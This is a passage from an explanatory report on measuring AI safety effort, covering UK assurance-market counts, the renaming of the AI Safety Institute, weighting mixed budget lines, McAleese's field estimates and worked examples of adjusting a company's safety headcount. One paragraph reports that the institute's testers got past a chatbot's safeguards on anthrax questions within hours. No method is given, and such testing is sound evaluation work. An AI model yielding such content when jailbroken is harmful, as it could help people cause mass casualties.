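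The sector's growth is also uncertain. DSIT says that the number of specialist firms rose from 17 to 84 in two years, but the 17 came from a different study, the government's 2023 survey of the AI industry. Official statistics have no industry code for AI, and the UK government's *Artificial intelligence sector study methodological annex* describes how researchers instead ran language models over websites, news, social media and other sources to find firms that fit an agreed list of categories. Some of the 67 additional specialists are probably new companies. Others may have existed in 2023 and started using the word "assurance" later, or been found only because Frontier searched differently.

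The numbers changed again in DSIT's follow-up, *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025). In the foreword, the minister wrote "over 524 companies", although the estimate had been 524, and the introduction cited the 2024 analysis for a count of 161 "UK-based" assurance firms. Most of the 524 may be foreign companies that sell in the UK, which would reconcile the two counts, but DSIT didn't explain the difference.

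Perspective Economics' *Market analysis of cyber security for AI and software security*, also commissioned by DSIT, used a narrower definition and found a much smaller sector of 66 UK firms that secure AI systems, 14 of them specialists.

The employee count is also getting old. A government contract notice from Contracts Finder (2023), apparently for this study, lists a £159,725 contract with Frontier for work between November 2023 and March 2024. In June 2026, *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*, from the industry body techUK, still used the count, stating that over 12,000 people "already work" in UK AI assurance. It adds that the field has no agreed framework for the skills they need.

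### Why 12,572 can't be added to a count of safety researchers

Adding the UK's 12,572 assurance employees to the 2022 estimate of about 300 full-time safety researchers worldwide would give nearly 13,000 people "working on AI safety", 98% of them from a single British industry survey. Most of the assurance employees presumably sell or carry out checks on AI products, rather than research how to control a model that deceives its users.

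The two groups also overlap by an unknown amount. DSIT included AI developers, so a safety researcher at a company's London office could be in both counts. It excluded universities, nonprofits and research organizations, where many safety researchers work, because they don't provide commercial services. The AI Security Institute isn't a firm, so it would also be left out. Subtracting the overlap would require a list of names, and even then the total would mix employees with full-time equivalents.

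The assurance count isn't dishonest, because DSIT wanted to measure a market that it hopes will grow, and it makes sense to include every company with something to sell. A hospital that wants to buy an independent check of its diagnostic software, for example, would rather know about the 524 firms than about 300 researchers.

The headcount does not measure the quality of the work, however. DSIT says the quality of the available tools is unclear, and cites a World Privacy Forum report in which about 38% of the AI governance tools examined mentioned, recommended or used faulty measures that could cause harm. The UK had no fully active certification scheme for AI assurance at the time.

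### When "safety" disappears from the name

Governments can also make safety work harder to find by renaming it. The UK's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute on February 14, 2025. Anyone who searches the department's current budget table for the old name will find nothing and could record a fall to zero, although the institute had £66 million that year.

Peter Kyle, the technology minister at the time, said that the institute's work "won't change", but the DSIT announcement that quoted him, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, did describe changes. The institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, and it would have a new criminal misuse team, working with the interior ministry on problems such as AI-generated images of child sexual abuse.

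The institute's central work seems to have continued. In 2026 its testers were still trying to get chatbots to explain how to make anthrax, and they broke through the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. They report such weaknesses to the companies, which try to fix them. In October the AI minister said the institute was evaluating the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

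Kyle was therefore mostly right about tests for dangerous capabilities, but less so about the wider scope of the institute, which had previously listed biased outputs and damage to democracy as safety concerns. Analysts who count fairness as part of safety should record a real loss, though its size is unclear without a list of the projects that ended. Those who count only catastrophic risks should record almost no change, and perhaps exclude the criminal misuse team.

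The same switch from "safety" to "security" can raise or lower a total. In 2025, it removed the institute from any search for "safety". A year later, the institute appeared under the heading "AI Security" alongside £295 million of cyber defense and biosecurity. A reader who searched for "safety" in the first year and "security" in the second would see an enormous increase, most of it due to the change in wording.

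Names are also inconsistent across countries. In May 2026 the UK institute agreed to share research and evaluation methods with the Australian AI Safety Institute. DSIT's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* also mentions an international network through which the UK institute shares its methods. This network is called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, so a search for either "safety" or "security" would miss it. Departments change their names as well. BIST's *Artificial Intelligence sector study* now carries the name of a Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, so a budget line that starts under DSIT may continue under another department. A reviewer can account for these changes by keeping a list of each body's former names and following its staff and budget across them.

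The American institute also dropped "safety" from its name in 2025, and is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The New York Times article compares the two institutes' funding, giving £360 million (about $480 million) for the British one and about $10 million "this year" for CAISI. The British sum is 48 times as large, but it covers several years. The planned £60 million a year is about $80 million at the same exchange rate, or eight times CAISI's budget.

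Even the corrected ratio compares only the two institutes. The American government also funds safety research through NSF, and the UK funds some outside its institute.

An institute's budget can also grow while its work gets harder. In a letter published in September 2026, the UK institute said that Anthropic had made clear no organization outside the United States had access to its Mythos 5.1 model. The following month the institute got its extra £120 million. Assessing what the money achieves would require knowing how many leading models the institute tested before their release, and how many it asked for but didn't get.

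### Giving mixed projects a partial weight

Many budget lines fund both safety and other work, so counting all or none of a line is crude. Climate finance has the same problem. When a donor country pays for a road with drainage that also protects a village from floods, only part of the cost is climate spending.

Governments that report aid to the OECD deal with this by giving each project a climate marker. "Principal" means that climate was a fundamental reason for the project, which would not have gone ahead without that aim. "Significant" means that climate was an explicit aim but not the main reason. Projects without a climate aim get a zero. The markers don't specify how much of each project's money to count, so many governments convert them into percentages, often 100%, 40% and 0%.

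Applied to AI safety, the calculation is

$$S = P + wM$$

where *P* is the spending on projects that are principally about safety, *M* is the spending on projects where safety is significant, and *w* is the weight for those mixed projects. Take an invented budget of £100 million, with £20 million principal, £50 million significant and £30 million unrelated:

| Weight for mixed projects | Safety spending (£ million) |
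|---:|---:|
| 0% | 20 |
| 20% | 30 |
| 40% | 40 |
| 60% | 50 |
| 100% | 70 |

The usual weight of 40% gives £40 million. Raising or lowering it by 20 percentage points changes the result by £10 million, even though government spending is the same. The weight matters more when more of a budget goes to mixed projects.

The main objection to a fixed weight is that nobody measured it. A project that spends 5% of its money on safety counts the same as one that spends 75%. The errors might cancel over hundreds of projects, but there is no reason to expect that in a package with five budget lines. Fixed weights also reward generous marking. Moving a £10 million project from "unrelated" to "significant" adds £4 million to the total, and one sentence about safety in the project's description might be enough to justify it.

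The European Union used these percentages to track climate spending in its 2014–2020 budget. In 2022 the European Court of Auditors, which checks the EU's finances, concluded that the reported total was too high, mainly because it greatly overstated the climate benefits of farm subsidies.

The weights are still better than counting every mixed project in full, as the "AI security" total does. Suppose an analyst marks the £120 million for the AI Security Institute as principal, and the £230 million for the biosecurity lab and the two cyber lines as significant, since they defend against threats that AI makes worse. The analyst marks the £65 million for disease surveillance and medical countermeasures as unrelated, because a health ministry would want them anyway.

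At 40%, safety spending is £212 million, about half of the published £415 million. It is £166 million at 20% and £258 million at 60%. Adding the National Agentic Security Unit, which the £415 million leaves out, would raise all three safety figures by £40 million.

Someone else could reasonably mark the budget lines differently. Medical countermeasures would also save lives after an attack planned with AI's help, and marking them as significant would raise the 40% estimate from £212 million to £238 million. A reader who counts only work on AI systems themselves would mark everything except the institute as unrelated and get £120 million. Two people can mark the lines separately, as in the blind audit of grants, and publish their disagreements.

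An analyst has to guess much less when a government gives the cost of each part of a project. The Treasury split its £165 million biosecurity initiative into £100 million for the lab and £65 million for everything else, so the two parts could get different markers here. It also gave a separate figure of £25 million for the Cyber Shield's fund for AI and cybersecurity companies. If the government published the fund's awards, an analyst could replace the 40% applied to the fund with the amount that went to making AI systems safer.

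## Combining the corrections into an adjusted estimate

Checking a safety figure line by line produces several corrections, each with its own uncertainty. Combining them is mostly arithmetic, but a few easy mistakes can make the result badly wrong. It also helps to compare the result with an independent estimate, which for staff is usually Stephen McAleese's count of the whole AI safety field.

### How McAleese counted the field

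McAleese listed every AI safety organization he could find, guessed the number of full-time equivalents (FTE) at each, and added up the guesses. In 2022 he got about 300 FTE of technical work and 100 of non-technical work, such as policy and advocacy. In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* he got about 600 technical and 500 non-technical FTE, or 1,100 in total.

For most organizations, he looked at the team page, LinkedIn and published work, then made what he called an "intuitive guess". For the big AI companies, he relied on research agendas and outputs, and counted only teams that work full time on technical safety or interpretability. That gave 40 FTE at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta. His non-technical table adds 10 FTE each for OpenAI and DeepMind but has no row for Anthropic.

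Because McAleese published the rows, anyone can check his sums. The technical rows add up to 629 FTE, or 604 without three groups that stopped technical safety work in 2024. The total shown in the table is still 645, which predates a correction. A reader had noticed that Apart Research appeared twice, with 10 FTE in one row and 40 in the other, and the table now has a single row of 30. The non-technical rows add up to 489, slightly less than the 500 in the summary. These differences are much smaller than the uncertainty in the guesses.

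Other readers disputed McAleese's guesses themselves. One thought DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI put its technical staff at about 18 FTE, compared with McAleese's 10. Someone at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence thought his estimate of 25 for the center was too high, because perhaps only a quarter of its work was relevant to governing very advanced AI. The published tables still have the original numbers for all three.

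A more general objection was that McAleese finds many people only years after they start. His 2022 data had fewer than 50 technical researchers working in the field in 2016, while his 2025 data had more than 100 for the same year. The commenter inferred that he must also be missing many people who are working now, and suggested an undercount of 50% to 100%. Taken literally, that would raise the 604 technical FTE to about 900 to 1,200.

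McAleese replied that he had included more organizations, which supports the objection, but also that he had changed his model, which weakens it. The 2022 model assumed that each organization started with one FTE and grew steadily. The 2025 model uses each organization's current staff for every year since it was founded, so it counts 30 safety researchers at DeepMind in 2010. Some of the upward revision therefore comes from the change in model and isn't evidence that the earlier estimate missed people.

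The increase from 400 to 1,100 isn't all growth, either. McAleese estimates that non-technical FTE grew by roughly 30% a year. At that rate, the 500 in 2025 would have been about 230 in 2022, more than twice the 100 he counted at the time. For technical work, his estimate of 21% a year gives about 340 in 2022, fairly close to his original 300. So a good part of the apparent fivefold increase in non-technical staff probably comes from a longer list of organizations. Quoting the two totals as a trend repeats, on a larger scale, the mistake of comparing a company's headcounts before and after it widens its definition.

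### The estimate of "a few thousand"

Some estimates of the field's size are much higher than 1,100. In *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours estimates that "a few thousand people" focus on the most important risks from artificial general intelligence. It suggests that McAleese's total may be too low because he includes only organizations that explicitly call themselves AI safety organizations. *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, also from 80,000 Hours, gives a similar estimate for the number of people working on major AI risks, but adds that not all of them work on the danger of AI systems seeking power.

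The criticism is right in principle, because a list built from labels misses an academic who studies how to control AI agents and calls it "reinforcement learning". But the larger estimate includes no list of organizations or calculation, so nobody can correct it row by row as readers did with McAleese's. The two estimates may also conflict less than they seem to, because 1,100 FTE could easily be 2,000 people if many work part time.

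McAleese's list isn't limited to organizations that use the label. It includes 15 FTE at the AI Now Institute, where Khlaaf and Myers West wrote their complaint that the AI safety field had made the word "safety" meaningless. 80,000 Hours describes the 1,100 FTE as people working on "existential risks from AI", which changes the unit from FTE to people and narrows the field to one that AI Now fits poorly.

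### Why two counts of the same companies differ

McAleese's figures for the large companies are far lower than those from Glass.ai, the firm that counted 373 safety staff for Olson in March 2026.

| Company | McAleese, technical FTE | McAleese, non-technical FTE | Glass.ai, people |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Anthropic | 40 | not listed | 119 |
| OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI | 45 | 20 | 254 |
| Total | 85 | 20 | 373 |

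McAleese has no row for xAI, so in the middle line his total covers two companies and Glass.ai's covers three. Glass.ai's total is about three and a half times his.

Anthropic's growth gives a rough estimate of how much of its gap comes from the difference in dates. The company grew from about 1,960 employees to 5,300 in the year to September 2026. At a steady rate, its workforce would have grown by a factor of about 1.6 in the six months between the two counts. If safety staff grew at the same rate, McAleese's count of 40 would have become about 66 by March.

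The remaining gap between 66 and 119 probably comes from differences in definition and method. Glass.ai used a broader definition of safety and counted temporary fellows and bug-bounty participants as whole people, while McAleese estimated full-time equivalents on technical research teams. Glass.ai also searched for individuals, while McAleese estimated each team's size from its publications. Without lists of names, nobody can say how much each difference contributes.

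Which figure to use depends on the question. A funder who wants to know how many technical researchers work on safety at Anthropic should start from McAleese's figure, and a legislator who wants to know how many employees protect the public should start from Glass.ai's. Both figures could still be too low because they can miss people who work on safety only some of the time, as McAleese acknowledged about his own.

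### A company that claims 500 safety staff

Suppose an invented company announces that 500 of its people work on AI safety. An analyst estimates that their combined safety hours are worth between 50% and 80% of 500 full-time jobs. After reading project descriptions and applying the tests for relabeled work, the analyst also estimates that between 30% and 70% of those hours are really safety work. The adjusted estimate is

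$$\text{Safety FTE} = H \times t \times p + U$$

where *H* is the published headcount, *t* is the average share of a full-time job that these people give to the work, *p* is the share of that time that passes the tests, and *U* is safety work by people the company left out.

Before accounting for *U*, the lowest result is 500 × 0.5 × 0.3, or 75 FTE. The highest is 500 × 0.8 × 0.7, or 280. The middle values, 65% and 50%, give about 163.

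The analyst then looks for safety work that the count missed. Suppose the company also has 200 engineers outside the safety count who repair training environments and maintain the monitors that watch its AI agents. If they spend 5% to 20% of their time on tasks that pass the same tests, they add 10 to 40 FTE. The full range becomes 85 to 320, with a middle value of about 188.

The allowance needs evidence, just as the deductions do. An analyst who is strict about what to remove but generous about what to add risks biasing the estimate toward what the company would like to hear. Checking whether any of the 200 engineers are already among the 500, perhaps as part-time reviewers, would avoid counting them twice.

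### Removing the same people twice

The formula can go wrong when the part-time staff are also the people doing the relabeled work. Suppose 300 of the 500 people work full time on the company's "safety" projects and the other 200 spend a quarter of their time on them, for a total of 350 FTE. The analyst finds that all 200 part-timers and 50 of the full-timers do relabeled work, which makes 250 people.

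The correct estimate is 250 FTE, because the people left after removing the relabeled staff are 250 full-timers. But an analyst working from the totals might subtract 150 for part-time hours and then 250 for relabeled staff, leaving 100. This subtracts the part-timers' missing hours twice, because the second step removes the same people as if each had worked full time.

Multiplying is better than subtracting, but it can still give the wrong answer if it applies a share of people to a total measured in working time. Here, half of the people do real safety work, and half of 350 is 175, which is 75 too low. If the 250 people doing relabeled work had all been full-timers, the calculation would still have given 175, but the right answer would have been 100.

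Going team by team avoids the problem. For each team, the analyst multiplies the number of people by their average share of time and by the share of that time that passes the tests, then adds up the results:

$$\text{Safety FTE} = \sum_i n_i\,t_i\,p_i + U$$

If the company will not describe its teams, the analyst has only the overall averages and should keep a wide range for *p*. In the example, the share of working time that passes the tests is 71% if the part-timers do most of the relabeled work and 29% if the full-timers do all of it. Uncertainty about who does the relabeled work is therefore enough to produce the whole 30% to 70% range.

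### How likely are the ends of the range?

A critic of the company might report "as few as 75" safety staff, and the company's press office might prefer "up to 280". Both figures are possible, but each requires two estimates to be at their extremes at once.

If every value in the two ranges is equally likely and the two are independent, about 6% of the possible results are below 100 FTE and about 3% are above 250. The middle 80% run from roughly 107 to 224. Adding the allowance for missing staff changes this to roughly 130 to 250, which is much narrower than 85 to 320.

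The two estimates may well be related. A company that counts part-timers as whole people may also be generous about what counts as safety, so both shares would tend to be low together. If they moved exactly in step, the middle 80% before the allowance would widen to between about 90 and 254. An analyst can publish both the full range and a narrower likely range, and say what the narrower one assumes.

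Adding up estimates for several companies requires the same care. If four companies each have a range of 75 to 280, their combined range is 300 to 1,120. If the errors are unrelated, they partly cancel, and the middle 80% of possible totals runs from only about 540 to 760. But if an analyst applies one overly strict definition to all four companies, every estimate will be too low, and the errors will add up instead of canceling.

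### Which assumption matters most

To find out which estimate deserves more work, the analyst can vary one at a time and keep the others at their middle values. The last column below shows the full range that remains if the company confirms the middle value for one of the three estimates and the other two stay uncertain.

| Assumption | Low and high values | Estimate at each value (FTE) | Full range once this is settled (FTE) |
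|---|---|---:|---:|
| Share of a full-time job | 50% and 80% | 150 and 225 | 108 to 268 |
| Share of that time that passes the tests | 30% and 70% | 123 and 253 | 135 to 240 |
| Safety work by uncounted staff | 10 and 40 FTE | 173 and 203 | 100 to 305 |

The share that passes the tests moves the result most, by 130 FTE, compared with 75 for the share of time and 30 for the uncounted staff. So an FTE total, though probably the easiest thing for a company to disclose, would help less than a description of what its safety teams do.

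The most useful single disclosure would be a list of teams, with each team's FTE and a sentence or two on its work. This would settle the time question and most of the relabeling question, leaving a range of about 173 to 203 in this example. It would also let readers apply their own definitions. The list wouldn't need to name anyone, which should reduce the worry about rivals recruiting staff.

Some of the spread in *p*, the share of work that passes, may come from disagreement about definitions, which more evidence won't resolve. Perhaps 30% to 40% of the work passes if only work the company wouldn't have done anyway counts, and 60% to 70% passes if any work that reduces a specific harm counts. It would then be clearer to publish separate estimates so readers can choose between the definitions. Before adding the uncounted staff, these would be 75 to 160 FTE under the strict definition and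 150 to 280 under the broad one.

### Counting one grant three times

Money is easier to double-count than people because it passes through several organizations, and each can truthfully report it. Suppose a donor gives $10 million to a fund that supports AI safety research. The fund spends $0.5 million on its own costs and passes $9.5 million to a university, which announces a $9.5 million safety program. Adding the donor's $10 million, the fund's $9.5 million grant and the university's $9.5 million program gives $29 million, nearly three times what the donor gave.

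An estimate can avoid double counting by always counting money at the same point in the chain. Counting at the donor shows how much people gave to safety, and counting at the recipient shows how much was available for research. Mixing the two is risky even with good records, because a list of donors may cover different years from a list of grants. Open Philanthropy helped pay for NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program, for example, so the same dollar could appear in Open Philanthropy's total, in NSF's, and in that of the University of Pennsylvania, whose researchers won some of the awards.

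People can appear twice in a field count for a similar reason. McAleese's 2022 estimate at first included researchers who posted on a technical forum, and a reader pointed out that several of the most prominent worked at organizations already on his list. He fixed this by checking about six months of authors by hand. His 2025 list still includes training programs and shared research offices, and some people there could also work for another listed group.

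### Writing down the result

An adjusted estimate is useful only if someone else can examine each correction separately. The table below shows what a record for the invented company might contain.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim as stated | "500 of our people work on AI safety" |
| Source and date | Company blog post of March 3, describing staff on January 31 |
| Definition applied | Work that reduces a specific harm from AI systems, whatever the team's name |
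| Part-time correction | 50% to 80% of headcount, from staff profiles and job advertisements |
| Relabeling correction | 30% to 70% of FTE pass, from two readers who sorted 60 project descriptions |
| Addition for uncounted staff | 10 to 40 FTE, from the company's own account of its engineering work |
| Overlap check | No engineer in the addition appears among the 500 |
| Adjusted range | 85 to 320 FTE, probably 130 to 250 |
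| Company's reply | Called the estimate too low and gave no other figure |

The claim's exact wording matters because "work on" and "work full time on" can differ by hundreds of FTE. Each correction has its own line so that a reader who disagrees with one can replace it without redoing the rest. A single 60% discount would not show how much came from part-time hours and how much from relabeling.

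The company should see the whole record before publication, with enough time to answer. A detailed record makes a useful answer more likely. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic objected to the Glass.ai count without offering other numbers. McAleese's readers could see individual rows, so they could report a duplicate or say that a figure of 10 should be 18. AI companies have stronger reasons for secrecy than a university research group does, so publishing rows may not persuade them to answer. But a company that sees "uptime engineering, 40 people, excluded" has something specific to correct, and readers can take its silence into account.

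The record also needs updating when the company replies, even if the reply raises the estimate. If the company shows that all 500 are full time, *t* becomes 100% and the range rises to between 160 and 390 FTE, although the relabeling estimate stays the same.

### When to leave a figure out

Discounting a figure makes sense only if there is evidence about the size of the error. Without that evidence, halving a doubtful figure to be safe makes the estimate seem more careful, but it is still doubtful.

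*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* provides a good example of a figure to leave out of a staff estimate. It found a clear fall in the share of Anthropic's publications that were about safety. A reader pointed out that many of the company's safety posts appear only on a separate alignment blog, which the analysis hadn't covered. Another reader added that AI companies rarely publish the research that makes their best models more capable, while DeepMind publishes a lot of work on other sciences.

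The missing blog makes Anthropic's safety share look too low, and the science papers do the same for DeepMind's. The unpublished capability research makes every company's share look too high. Nobody outside the companies knows how large most of these effects are, so there is no sensible percentage to adjust the figures by. A planned new version of the analysis would include the missing posts but still lack the unpublished research.

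The adjusted estimate should also exclude figures with no traceable source, figures whose issuers won't explain what was counted, and claims whose plausible range would cover almost everything. Musk's statement that safety is everyone's job at xAI could mean anything from zero FTE to the entire workforce, and adding a range that wide would swamp the better estimates. The "few thousand" from 80,000 Hours is more informative because it comes from people who know the field well, but it is still better quoted alongside the total than included in it.

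Leaving a figure out is different from entering zero. If an analyst totals the safety staff at five companies but can't estimate the number at one, the total should be labeled "four of five companies" and the label should name the missing company. Otherwise, readers will assume the fifth company has no safety staff.
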